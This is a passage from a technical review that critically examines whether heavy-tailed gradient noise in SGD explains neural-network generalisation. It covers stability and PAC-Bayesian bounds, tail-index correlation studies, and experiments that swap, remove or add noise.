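
where Γ is the gamma function. Heavier tails make Γ(1 − 1/α) larger, because extreme weights become more common. But if s is large, they also make the last factor smaller. The table shows the bound relative to its value at α = 2:

| Average squared input s | α = 2 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
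| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 14 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Heavier tails help only until the tail index α falls to a threshold, which is about 1.7 for s = 100 and about 1.2 for s = 10,000. For s = 1 they never help. The paper also proves a lower bound on stability with the same dependence on α, so for this model the threshold is not just the result of a loose bound.

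The threshold depends on what one holds fixed while changing α. The paper fixes the noise strength in the continuous equation, so a step of size η adds noise of scale η^(1/α), which shrinks as α falls. At s = 10,000, the step size should be no more than about 1/10,000. At that step size, the noise scale is 0.01 for α = 2 but less than 0.0005 for α = 1.2. Lowering α therefore makes the typical noise much weaker as well as making its tails heavier.

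An SGD step multiplies gradient noise of scale σ by η, whatever α is. If the scale of each step's noise stays fixed in the one-weight model, stability at p = 1 gets steadily worse as the tails get heavier, with α falling from 2 to 1, for every step size below 1/s.

The model also sets all the regression targets to zero, on the grounds that they do not interact with α. The best weight is then zero for every dataset, so the generalisation gap comes only from the random spread of the weights around zero. This leaves out ordinary overfitting, in which the network learns accidental features of the training data.

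Raj, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to some non-convex losses in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions*. Their main condition is that the gradient pulls the weights back when they are far from the origin. They bound the Wasserstein distance between the weight distributions for two neighbouring datasets. This distance is the smallest average distance the weights must move to turn one distribution into the other. Bounding it also bounds the generalisation gap for any surrogate loss that changes at a limited rate.

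They again found that heavier tails lower the bound only down to a threshold. Their printed formula for this threshold gives about 0.92, which cannot be right, because the bound applies only above α = 1 and grows to infinity as α approaches 1. Calculated directly from their bound, the threshold is about 1.01 for a million weights. So for a large network, heavier tails lower this bound over almost the whole range of α where it applies.

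### A bound that can go either way

Dupuis and Şimşekli (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed SDEs through the Fractional Fokker-Planck Equation*, studied essentially the same Lévy-driven equation but reached a different conclusion about large networks. They used a PAC-Bayesian bound, under which the generalisation gap is small if the distribution of the trained weights stays close to a reference distribution chosen without seeing the data.

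Their reference is the distribution that the weights would reach under noise and weight decay alone. The fractional Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density of the weights changes over time under heavy-tailed noise. With it, they calculated how fast the two distributions can separate. The gradient of the training loss drives them apart, while the noise limits the separation. For purely heavy-tailed noise of strength σ₁, the bound is

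gap ≤ 2c √[(K/(nσ₁^α)) · G + (Λ + ln(3/ζ))/n]

with probability at least 1 − ζ. Here G is the expected squared gradient added up over training, Λ measures how far the starting distribution is from the reference, and c limits how much the loss varies between examples. For a large number of weights d, the constant K is approximately

K ≈ P · d^(1 − α/2) / R^(2 − α)

where P depends only on α and stays between about 0.5 and 1.25. The effect of α therefore depends mainly on σ₁√d/R. If this is well below 1, heavier tails lower the bound, and if it is above 1, they raise it.

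Weak noise and small networks put training in the regime where heavy tails help, but the boundary of that regime depends on R, a number that describes how closely the smoothing effect of heavy-tailed noise matches that of Brownian noise at small scales. Dupuis and Şimşekli could not calculate R. They assumed that one positive value works for all times and almost all datasets, and that it does not depend on α, σ₁ or d. They estimated this value from the network size at which the effect of α reversed in their experiments, so those experiments cannot independently test the predicted location of the boundary.

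The bound also depends on α through G, although the formula doesn't show this explicitly. Large jumps can move the weights to places with steep gradients, which would increase G even in the regime where the rest of the bound falls.

### A bound can fall while the error rises

An upper bound on the generalisation gap can fall while the gap itself rises. For example, a change in α might lower the bound from 60% to 40% while the true gap rises from 2% to 5%. Only a matching lower bound, or an upper bound known to be close to the true gap, would rule this out.

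The tail index α enters the bound of Raj and colleagues only through an upper limit on the average length of the weight vector. The true average can be calculated when the loss is half the squared length of a vector of a million weights. In that case, when α falls from 2 to 1.5, the upper limit drops from about 4 billion to about 90 million, but the true average rises from 1,000 to about 1,630.

The same change in α can also lower one bound and raise another. For a million weights and a noise strength of 1, it lowers the bound of Raj and colleagues by a factor of about 45. With R = 1 and G held fixed, it raises the main term in the bound of Dupuis and Şimşekli by a factor of about 7. Both bounds can be correct as upper limits, but at most one of them can change in the same direction as the true gap.

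The same problem affects comparisons between algorithms. In *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Dang, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) extended the stability results to momentum, in which each update also depends on a running velocity. For quadratic losses, their bound is always larger with momentum than without. They concluded that momentum and heavy tails can interact badly, but said they could not yet explain why.

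The continuous equations can be solved exactly when there is only one weight. With α = 1.5, a curvature of 1, a friction of 2.5 and the same noise coefficient in both equations, replacing one training example changes the expected absolute error about 27% less with momentum than without it, even though the bound with momentum is several times larger. The researchers did find larger gaps with momentum in simulations, but they had multiplied its noise coefficient by 1/η, which was 20. The theorem therefore does not show that momentum makes generalisation worse under heavy-tailed noise.

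### Heavy tails without infinite variance

All the bounds that depend on α assume a power law, but the measurements across minibatches mostly do not support one. Tong and colleagues instead use their β-heavy-tailed noise, which has no finite tail index because all its moments are finite. Its tails can still be heavier than those of sub-Weibull noise, whose tail probability is at most of order exp(−cx^θ) for some positive c and θ.

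Their guarantees get worse as the tails get heavier. After T steps, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds contain the factor

exp(2 (ln(T/δ))^(1/β))

where a smaller β allows heavier tails. With T = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this factor is about 160 at β = 3, 3,100 at β = 2 and 350,000 at β = 1.5. Clipping the gradients removes some of the other assumptions but leaves the same factor.

These results do not directly contradict the claim that heavy tails improve generalisation, because they mainly concern a different quantity. They bound the size of the gradient of the expected loss on new data, which shows whether SGD gets close to a point where that loss is level, but the loss there could still be high. To bound the loss itself, the paper adds the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient guarantees a loss close to the lowest possible value. The analysis treats noise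 only as an obstacle, so it could not show the benefit proposed in 2019, which is escape from narrow minima.

### Are any of the bounds informative for real networks?

With 50,000 examples, B = L = 1 and 99% confidence, the dimension bound limits the generalisation gap to about 3.1% at α = 2 and 2.5% at α = 1.2. Replacing the dimension with the number of weights, say a million, would raise the limit to more than 2,000%. Almost all of the improvement comes from describing training as a continuous random path, and it is already there with Brownian noise (α = 2). Heavier tails reduce the bound only slightly further.

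But the formula cannot be valid at this sample size for every network. A large network can fit 50,000 images with random labels in ten classes, which gives a gap of about 90 percentage points. The dimension in the bound is at most 2, and even with L = 1,000,000 the limit would be only about 5.6%. The theorem can be correct only if 50,000 examples are too few for it to apply to such a network, or if one of its other assumptions fails, for example because the path depends too strongly on the data. The part of the bound that involves α therefore does not distinguish a network that generalises from one that has memorised its labels.

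The pruning bound is far too large to be informative. One of the networks that Barsbey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 19 million weights. If 10% of them remain after pruning, one term of the bound alone is about 27, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. For this term to fall below 1, the network would have to work with only about 1,200 of its weights.

Ignoring other constants, the 2023 stability bound grows as d^((1+α)/2)/n. For a million weights (d) and 50,000 examples (n), this is about 20,000 at α = 2 and 630 at α = 1.5. Dupuis and Şimşekli also object that the bound cannot explain generalisation when a network has more weights than examples. The guarantees of Tong and colleagues have the same limitation because they contain a factor of d/n.

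The bound of Dupuis and Şimşekli depends less strongly on d, and one can estimate it during training after choosing a value for R. It still overestimates the gap in their experiments, because it keeps growing with training time. They also derived a version without this growth, but some of its terms are hard to calculate in practice.

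## Does a smaller tail index go with better test performance?

In several experiments on image classifiers, the networks with the highest estimated tail index had the worst test accuracy. But these networks had generally been trained with the lowest noise scale η/b, which tends to go with worse test accuracy regardless of how heavy the tails are. When the researchers who proposed the theory compared tail index with test accuracy, the direction of the correlation depended on the loss function.

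### The test from 2019

Şimşekli and colleagues tested this in the longer version of their 2019 paper. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, combining four batch sizes from 24 to 192 with five step sizes from 0.9375 to 15. They scaled down each layer's output, which allows larger step sizes than usual. They trained with cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, and with hinge loss, which drops to zero once the network classifies an example correctly by a wide enough margin. As in their other experiments, they pooled the gradient noise across coordinates to estimate its tail index.

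Test error fell as η/b rose under both losses, consistent with earlier work on the noise scale. The estimates of α stayed close to 1, but a lower α went with lower test error under one loss and higher test error under the other. The researchers concluded that they could not attribute the better performance to lower α. They still took the correlation under both losses, even with opposite signs, as a hint of some connection.

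That hint is weak. The 20 combinations of step size and batch size give only eight different values of η/b, and the researchers averaged α and test error over combinations with the same value. Test error falls as η/b rises, so any quantity that changes steadily with η/b will correlate with test error across these eight points, positively if the quantity also falls and negatively if it rises.

The averaging also hid the most useful comparisons. Up to four combinations of step size η and batch size b had the same noise scale η/b, which gives 20 pairs to compare. If the setting with the lower α had usually been the one with the lower test error in these pairs, the noise scale could not have explained the difference.

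The change of sign is less surprising given that a pooled estimate depends on how unequal and how correlated the noise is across weights. Late in training, hinge loss gives no gradient on examples that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin, while cross-entropy still gives a small one. This difference could easily change the pattern of noise across weights without changing the tails across minibatches.

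The AlexNet results in the same paper go against the theory more directly, because the lowest estimates of the tail index α came from networks too narrow to perform well. Şimşekli and colleagues saw similar behaviour in very small fully connected networks.

### Later experiments on the weights

The later experiments estimated the tail index of the weights instead of the noise. They all used the estimator of Mohammadi and colleagues, but they combined the layers in different ways and stopped training at different points.

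| Experiment | Networks and data | Tail index reported | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Şimşekli and colleagues, 2020 | VGG4 to VGG19 on CIFAR-10 | Highest of any layer | 100 epochs |
| Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues | Three-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | Each layer separately, and the median for VGG11 | 10,000 steps |
| Barsbey and colleagues | Fully connected networks with 4 and 6 hidden layers and a convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Mean over layers | Until 100% training accuracy and a loss below 0.00005 |
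| *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* | Similar networks, also on CIFAR-100 | Mean over layers | The same, but 99% and 0.01 on CIFAR-100 |

The way layers' tail indices are combined can change which network appears to have heavier tails. Suppose one network's layers have indices of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.0, and another's are all 1.8. The first has heavier tails by the mean or the median, but lighter tails by the maximum. Barsbey and colleagues call the mean a heuristic without a clear theoretical meaning. The maximum has a clearer justification, because the largest index determines the dimension bound presented with the 2020 experiment.

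In that experiment, Şimşekli and colleagues used seven step sizes, four batch sizes and networks with between 1.3 million and 20 million weights. They describe the tail index and the generalisation gap as strongly correlated, but give no correlation coefficient. VGG4 had the fewest weights but a much larger gap and a higher tail index than the other networks, so the gap did not simply grow with the number of weights. Some estimates of the tail index were above 2, which is impossible for an α-stable distribution. The researchers attributed this to the estimator.

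The experiments also compared the tail index of the weights with two other predictors of the generalisation gap. The noise scale, η/b, tracked the gap only in the 16- and 19-layer networks, and Martin and Mahoney's metric, based on the eigenvalues of the weight matrices, failed in the shallower networks. The tail index correlated best with the gap overall. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the tail index might help predict generalisation better than the noise scale alone.

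However, the comparison across depths was biased against η/b, because this ratio contains no information about the architecture. VGG4 also differs greatly from VGG19. It has just one convolutional layer and one linear layer, and about 99% of its weights are in the linear one. Any measure that detects this difference could help predict VGG4's large gap, even if the measure is unrelated to tails.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues plotted the tail index α against η/b, not against test performance. Using their result as evidence about generalisation requires the separate finding that networks trained with a higher η/b tend to do better on new data. Even together, these two correlations don't guarantee that α is correlated with test error. If α and test error each had a correlation of −0.7 with η/b, the correlation between them could be anywhere from about zero to 1.

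The fully connected networks in that study also trained for only 10,000 steps, which is two passes over CIFAR-10 at the largest batch size (10) and a fifth of a pass at a batch size of 1. At the smallest step size, 0.0001, many weights would still be close to their random starting values, which normally have light tails. Part of the fall in α at higher η/b could therefore be due to the weights having moved further from those starting values.

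Barsbey and colleagues had the better design for comparing test performance, because they trained every network to 100% training accuracy and nearly the same loss. They used no momentum, batch normalisation or explicit regularisation. The networks with the highest tail index consistently had the worst test accuracy, but this does not show that accuracy improved steadily as the tail index fell.

The least-squares paper used almost the same design and reports that accuracy improved as α fell, but only down to a threshold. It also describes the results of Barsbey and colleagues as only partially monotonic. This counts against the earlier claim that heavier tails always help, but not against a more limited benefit.

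*Generalization Bounds using Lower Tail Exponents in Stochastic Optimizers* (Hodgkinson, Simsekli and colleagues, 2021) reports correlations between generalisation error and a different exponent, the lower tail exponent, in a variety of networks. This exponent describes how the probability of a very small move shrinks with its size, whereas the tail index describes very large moves. The two can be unrelated. For a single α-stable variable, the probability of a value within r of zero is proportional to r for small r, so the lower exponent is 1 whatever α is. These correlations therefore do not show that large jumps help.

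### What the weight estimates measure

In the theory of heavy-tailed weights, the tail index describes x, the displacement of the weights from a minimum w*. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues could calculate w* for their linear regressions and subtract it from the weights. Nobody knows w* for a deep network, so Barsbey and colleagues subtracted only the median weight before estimating the tail index.

The remaining numbers are mostly the learned weights. Barsbey and colleagues also averaged the weights over 1,000 further steps, which reduces the contribution of x. By then the training loss was below 0.00005, so the gradients on most examples were tiny and the weights probably moved little. Their tail index therefore mainly describes how much the learned weights differ in size, not how far the weights move around a minimum during training.

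The estimates can also be very close to 2. Barsbey and colleagues show a representative convolutional layer with an index of about 1.95. They report qualitatively the same results from another version of their estimator, which treats each weight as a separate draw. In a layer with 2.4 million weights, that second version would also give about 1.95 for Gaussian weights whose standard deviations typically differ by about 30%.

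An estimate of how unequal the weights are can still be useful. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks with a lower α kept much more of their test accuracy after pruning, whether the pruning removed small weights, small singular values or whole convolutional kernels. Removing whole units from the fully connected networks worked less well. Very unequal weights would be enough to explain this, even if their sizes did not follow a power law. But the share of accuracy a network keeps after pruning does not show how well the original network generalised.

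### Other things that change with the tail index

Raising η/b tends to lower the tail index α, but it also strengthens the gradient noise and usually leads to flatter minima and lower test error. If the logarithm of η/b had a correlation of −0.9 with α and −0.8 with test error, α and test error would have a correlation of 0.72 even if neither affected the other. A strong correlation across runs with different η/b is therefore weak evidence that the tails affect test error.

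The threshold in the least-squares paper has the same problem. Smith and Le had already found that test accuracy peaks at an intermediate noise scale. If α falls steadily as η/b rises, accuracy will also peak at an intermediate α. The paper's theory predicts a threshold too, so the result fits both explanations.

The simulations in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* allow a more specific test, because the threshold in the paper's theory depends on the variance of the inputs. They used linear regressions with 100 or 250 weights and 1,000 examples, and added noise with a chosen α. With high-variance inputs, the generalisation error first fell and then rose as α decreased, as predicted. But lowering α also weakened the noise, as it does in the paper's theory. Reducing α from 2 to 1.2 cut the scale of each step's noise by more than half.

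In the image experiments, most of the variation in η/b came from the step size η. Barsbey and colleagues used only two batch sizes, 50 and 100, but η/b on MNIST varied by a factor of about 180 to 640, depending on the network. A larger step size can lead to a flatter minimum even without minibatch noise, because full gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature is above 2/η. Their results could therefore partly reflect the step size itself rather than the strength or tails of the noise.

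Training length is a more serious problem in the 2020 experiment. If every run lasts the same number of epochs, the step size multiplied by the number of steps is proportional to η/b. Across the grid used by Şimşekli and colleagues, this product ranges from about 0.2 to 1,560, a factor of 8,000. A run at the low end may not have fitted the training data at all, and its generalisation gap could be small simply because its training and test accuracy were both poor.

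Curvature could even make a lower tail index α go with a higher test error. In the model of Jiao and Keller-Ressel, doubling the largest curvature at a fixed η/b can lower the upper limit on α from 3 to 2, so sharper minima tend to have heavier tails. The correlation would follow if sharper minima also generalise worse.

### Separating the tail index from the noise scale

A better comparison would use runs with the same η/b and the same training loss. The three explanations considered so far make different predictions for it:

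| Explanation | Runs with different η/b | Runs with the same η/b and training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier tails improve generalisation | Lower α goes with lower test error | Lower α goes with lower test error |
| η/b affects both α and test error | Lower α goes with lower test error | No correlation |
| Sharper minima have heavier tails and generalise worse | Either direction | Lower α goes with higher test error |

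These predictions assume each explanation acts alone. In a real network, a benefit from heavy tails and harm from sharpness could cancel out, so an experiment would also need to measure curvature. Even a clear correlation at fixed η/b would not prove that α affects test error, since something else about the solution could affect both. But it would rule out the simplest alternative, that differences in η/b produce the correlation.

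The experiments above do not report their results this way. A more common way to separate the effects of training settings is to use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of runs. It is the share of pairs in which the run with the higher α also has the higher test error, minus the share in which that run has the lower test error. A value of 1 means that ordering the runs by α also orders them by test error, and −1 means that the two orders are exactly reversed.

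*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) warns that a single τ can be misleading when runs differ in both step size and batch size. A measure that predicts the effect of step size well might get a high overall τ even if it predicts the effect of batch size no better than chance.

An index can even have a positive overall τ while getting the effect of batch size wrong. Take six step sizes η, each ten times the last, and six batch sizes b, each double the last. Suppose that test error depends only on η/b and falls as η/b rises. An index that falls as η × b rises then ranks every pair correctly if only the step size differs and every pair incorrectly if only the batch size differs. Its overall τ is still 0.62, because the step sizes cover a much wider range than the batch sizes.

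"Granulated" coefficients avoid this because they are computed by changing one setting at a time. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) uses a grid of six step sizes and six batch sizes, and reports one coefficient for step size, one for batch size and their average. In the example above these would be 1, −1 and 0, showing that the correlation has opposite signs for the two settings. The paper tests measures of the shape of the training path, not the tail index, but the same grid would work for α.

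But granulated coefficients alone would not separate α from η/b, because changing either the step size or the batch size also changes η/b. If α and test error both fall whenever η/b rises, both coefficients will be 1. One would also have to compare runs along the diagonals of the grid, where step size and batch size change together and η/b stays the same.

Those runs might have almost the same tail index. In the Gaussian regression model with a million weights, the value of η/b at which the variance becomes infinite changes by only 0.005% when the batch size increases from 50 to 100. Real networks have very unequal curvature, so α could vary more, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will vary enough for a useful comparison. Repeating runs with different random seeds may not help, since Şimşekli and colleagues found no significant difference in their estimates between seeds.

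Dupuis and Şimşekli avoided this difficulty by setting α directly in simulations of their Lévy-driven equation, using a two-layer network on MNIST. They varied α from 1.6 to 2 and the width from 40 to 200 units, then calculated Kendall's τ between α and the accuracy gap at each width, repeating the procedure with ten random seeds. The effect of α reversed at a certain network size, so a smaller α did not consistently go with better generalisation.

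## What happens to test accuracy when the noise is changed or removed?

The correlations between tail index and test accuracy are hard to interpret because the noise scale η/b can affect both. A more direct test is to change the shape of the noise but keep its covariance, which sets its strength in each direction. If heavy tails make SGD generalise, Gaussian noise with the same covariance should give worse test accuracy. If accuracy doesn't change, either the original noise was not heavy-tailed or its tails did not matter, and either would count against the 2019 explanation.

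### Gaussian noise with the same covariance

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, ran this test. They started from the fact that a minibatch gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients g₁, …, gₙ on all n training examples:

g(w) = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₙgₙ

In SGD, the coefficient cᵢ is 1/b if example i is in the minibatch and zero otherwise. Wu and colleagues instead drew the coefficients from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances, so at any given weights the gradient noise is exactly Gaussian and has the same covariance as SGD noise. They multiplied each example's loss by its coefficient, added up the results and took the gradient of the sum. This avoids computing the noise covariance matrix, which has 128 million entries even for their smallest network, with 11,330 weights, but every step needs the whole training set.

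With 25,000 training examples and batches of 100, an SGD step uses only 0.4% of the examples, whereas the Gaussian version uses nearly all of them. About 47% of the examples have a negative coefficient in the Gaussian version, which pushes the weights towards a higher loss on those examples.

The researchers compared the two methods on four tasks:

| Training data | Network | SGD batch size |
|---|---|---|
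| 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images | Small convolutional network | 50 |
| 25,000 images from SVHN (photographed house numbers) | VGG-11 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100 |

The Gaussian version reached about the same test accuracy as SGD on all four and tended to converge faster. Wu and colleagues show these accuracies only as curves, so readers could miss a difference of a fraction of a percentage point.

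Another experiment used noise with heavier tails than SGD's but the same covariance. Each noise sample combined the gradients of a small random batch, weighted by Gaussian coefficients and rescaled to match the covariance of SGD noise. On Fashion-MNIST the small batches had 10 examples, compared with 50 for SGD. If the gradients on single examples already have heavier tails than a Gaussian, this change multiplies the excess kurtosis of the noise by roughly 15 or more. Test accuracy again stayed about the same. Moderately heavier tails therefore brought no visible benefit, but the noise still had finite variance, so the result does not show what a true power law would do.

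The swap may have changed very little in ResNet-18, because Xie and colleagues found that the noise in most of its weights already passed as Gaussian at this batch size. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what heavy tails would do in that network if they were present.

The experiment also does not test the later theory of heavy-tailed weights. Gaussian coefficients preserve the mean and variance of M, the random factor that multiplies displacements from a minimum. In linear regression, those two quantities alone determine the step size at which the variance of the weights becomes infinite, so that step size does not change.

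Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect their result. With a quadratic loss, the expected loss at the end of training depends only on the mean and covariance of the final weights, which depend only on the mean and covariance of the noise. But a quadratic loss has a single minimum, so the argument doesn't address which basin SGD ends up in, which is where Şimşekli and colleagues thought heavy tails mattered.

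The paper reports exact accuracies only for a different experiment, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. SGD reached 76.38% with batches of 500, but only 72.78% with batches of 2,000 and 59.16% with batches of 5,000. Giving the examples in each large batch random Gaussian coefficients raised accuracy to 76.83% for batches of 2,000 and 76.46% for batches of 5,000. Large-batch training can therefore recover its lost accuracy without power-law noise. However, the researchers tuned the strength of the added noise to get the best accuracy, so the comparison did not hold noise strength fixed.

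### Different noise, same covariance

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes*, found a way to match covariances with less computation. They trained a simple convolutional network and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs, with constant step sizes and no batch normalisation. They first ran ordinary SGD with eight step sizes and five batch sizes. Test accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of η/b, the ratio of step size to batch size. For a given ratio, neither the step size nor the batch size made a significant difference.

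That result alone does not distinguish Gaussian from α-stable noise, because the strength of α-stable noise in the continuous-time model also depends on step size and batch size only through η/b. In more informative experiments, the researchers took SGD runs with weak noise and added a multiple of the difference between the gradients on two extra minibatches, which is zero on average and has covariance proportional to that of SGD noise. They chose the multiple to match the noise covariance of a different SGD run over the same amount of training time.

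One set of runs used a small step size, with enough added noise to match SGD with a step size eight times as large. Eight small steps replace one large step. If the weights barely move in between, the total noise over the eight steps has the same covariance as the noise in the large step, but only about 5% of its excess kurtosis. Another set used batches of 256 or 512, with noise added to match SGD with batches of 128 at the same step size. This lowers the excess kurtosis of each step's noise to 25–30% of its value with batches of 128.

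In both sets, test accuracy stayed close to the straight line from ordinary SGD. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the covariance of the noise strongly predicts test accuracy, whatever the noise's other properties. Like Wu and colleagues, they show the accuracies only in plots.

Their result is hard to reconcile with strongly heavy-tailed noise. If the gradients on single examples were α-stable with α = 1.2, the multiple that matches Gaussian noise would be far too large. In the first set of runs, it would make the noise about 2.8 times as strong as in the SGD run it was supposed to match. Ordinary SGD would need an η/b about 500 times as large to produce noise that strong, and the whole grid of SGD runs covers only a 2,048-fold range. The points should therefore have landed far from the line.

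The paper's theorem is weaker evidence than its experiments. It shows that SGD with small steps behaves like an equation driven by Brownian motion with the same noise covariance, even if the noise in each step is far from Gaussian. But it assumes that the size of the noise is bounded, and Cheng and colleagues say it does not cover heavy-tailed noise. The error bound also shrinks only as the eighth root of the step size, so halving the bound requires steps 256 times smaller.

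Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations*, also modified SGD so that it approaches a Gaussian limit. One way to construct such an algorithm is to combine two independent minibatch gradients, g and g′:

½(1 + √(2m − 1)) · g + ½(1 − √(2m − 1)) · g′

The two coefficients add up to 1, so the average gradient stays the same, but the noise covariance becomes m times as large. Dividing the step size by m restores the original covariance per unit of training time. As m grows, each stretch of training contains more random steps, each of them smaller, and their sum approaches a Gaussian.

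Increasing m changes the size of the steps as well as the shape of the noise. If accuracy stays the same as m grows, neither property matters much, but a drop in accuracy could come from either. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) describes work that compared SGD with a finely discretised version of the Gaussian equation to look for differences when η/b is large. Such differences would not by themselves be evidence of heavy tails, since large steps alone can make a continuous equation a poor approximation of SGD.

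### Training without minibatch noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed minibatch noise altogether. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the gradient on all 50,000 images at every step, and changed the training procedure until it matched SGD:

| Training procedure | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
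| Full batch, as many passes over the data as SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many passes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with a stronger penalty | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Random cropping and flipping of the images still added randomness to these runs. To remove it, the researchers made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on that fixed collection. Full-batch training reached 95.11% test accuracy, and SGD on the same collection reached 95.20%. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after retuning.

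The same recipe beat SGD by about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. It did about 0.5 points worse on VGG-16, where SGD's own results varied by more than that. So these networks do not need minibatch noise of any shape to generalise well on CIFAR-10.

An obvious reply is that the gradient penalty imitates the noise. This is true, and Geiping and colleagues designed it that way. Earlier theory had found that SGD with a finite step size behaves approximately as if it were minimising

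f(w) + (η/4) · (average of ‖g_B‖² over the minibatches B)

where g_B is the gradient on minibatch B. The researchers added this penalty explicitly, using fixed blocks of images in place of random minibatches. The penalty splits into two parts:

average of ‖g_B‖² = ‖∇f‖² + average of ‖g_B − ∇f‖²

The last term is the total variance of the gradient noise. The penalty therefore steers training towards weights where minibatch noise would be weak. Reducing the blocks from 128 images to 32 makes this term about four times as large, so the penalty in the last row is stronger.

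The reply does not support the heavy-tail explanation, because the penalty imitates only the variance of the noise, not its tails, and causes no random jumps. The researchers also clipped the full gradient to a length of at most 0.25, so no single gradient could cause an enormous step.

The penalty accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Longer training and clipping closed about 91% of the gap between full-batch training and SGD before the researchers added it. The penalty's 1.8 percentage points still matter, because they cut the error rate from about 6.2% to 4.3%. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81%, a gain within the variation between runs, as one would expect if SGD already has a similar effect.

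Adding simple noise to full-batch training did not work nearly as well. The original 300-step setup reached 75.42% accuracy. One kind of additive noise lowered this to 61.41%, and one kind of multiplicative noise raised it to 79.25%. This fits the earlier evidence that the directions of the noise matter.

The experiment shows that full-batch training can reach a solution as good as SGD's without minibatch noise. The noise could still help SGD reach its solution in ordinary training. Full-batch training needed ten times as many passes over the data, so it is not a practical replacement for SGD.

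### Adding heavy-tailed noise

The best interventional evidence in favour of heavy tails comes from adding them. Wang and colleagues tested their theory that clipped heavy-tailed noise avoids narrow minima by changing the gradient to

g_small + Z · (g′_small − g_large)

where g_small and g′_small are gradients on small batches and g_large is the gradient on a much larger one. The difference in brackets is approximately a draw of SGD noise. The random multiplier Z is half of a Pareto variable, which has a power-law tail, here with an index of 1.4. The researchers then clipped the update.

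They trained LeNet on 1,200 Fashion-MNIST images, 200 of which had randomly assigned labels, and VGG11 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. These are the average test accuracies over five runs, for the version of the method that uses the same small batch twice:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-batch SGD | 68.66% | 82.87% | 69.39% |
| Small-batch SGD | 69.20% | 85.92% | 74.42% |
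| Small-batch SGD with clipping | 68.77% | 85.95% | 74.38% |
| Added heavy-tailed noise, no clipping | 64.43% | 38.85% | 40.50% |
| Added heavy-tailed noise with clipping | 70.06% | 88.37% | 75.87% |

Clipped heavy-tailed noise clearly improves test accuracy on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST the gain is small compared with the variation between runs. Training with this noise also led to flatter minima on average. On SVHN, small random changes to the final weights changed the training loss by 0.005 with the clipped noise, compared with 0.037 for small-batch SGD.

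With data augmentation and a decreasing step size, the better version of the method raised accuracy from 89.54% to 90.67% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.32% to 65.44% on CIFAR-100. The larger gain, on CIFAR-100, starts from a low baseline. Wu and colleagues reached 76% on that dataset with ordinary SGD, although they used a different network.

Wang and Rhee reran the first three comparisons in 2025 and found similar accuracies. The results on flatness were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the version in the table again had higher average accuracy than small-batch SGD, but its minima were sharper on average (0.060 against 0.039), though both figures had wide uncertainty. Flatter minima may therefore not explain all of the gain.

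### Heavier tails or stronger noise?

The added noise changed the strength of the SGD noise as well as its tails. A standard Pareto variable is never below 1, so Z is never below 0.5. In the version that reuses the same small batch, the noise before clipping is therefore at least 1.5 times as strong as ordinary SGD noise at every step, and about 2.75 times as strong on average. Cutting the batch size from 100 to somewhere between 13 and 44 would give Gaussian noise of comparable strength. Since test accuracy often improves with a higher noise scale, the extra strength alone might produce some or all of the gain.

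None of the comparisons separates the effect of heavier tails from that of stronger noise. Small-batch SGD with clipping has both lighter tails and weaker noise than the proposed method. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wang and Rhee ran a control with Gaussian noise of matching covariance. Such a control is possible only with clipping, because noise with a tail index of 1.4 otherwise has infinite variance. One could measure the covariance of the clipped updates and match it. The Gaussian coefficients of Wu and colleagues would give the noise roughly the right directions, and a constant multiplier could set its strength.

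In the three basic comparisons, the two methods also differed at the end of training. The researchers switched the heavy-tailed method, but not small-batch SGD, to large batches for the last 5,000 steps to reduce the noise and let the weights settle near a minimum. In the experiments with data augmentation, both methods ended with ordinary small-batch updates, so this difference cannot explain those gains.

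A matched control might still show that heavy tails help, but that would not mean ordinary SGD has them. Wang and colleagues fitted power laws to their networks' own gradient noise at the beginning, middle and end of training. The estimated tail index was never below 5.0, and other diagnostics suggested that the noise did not follow a power law.

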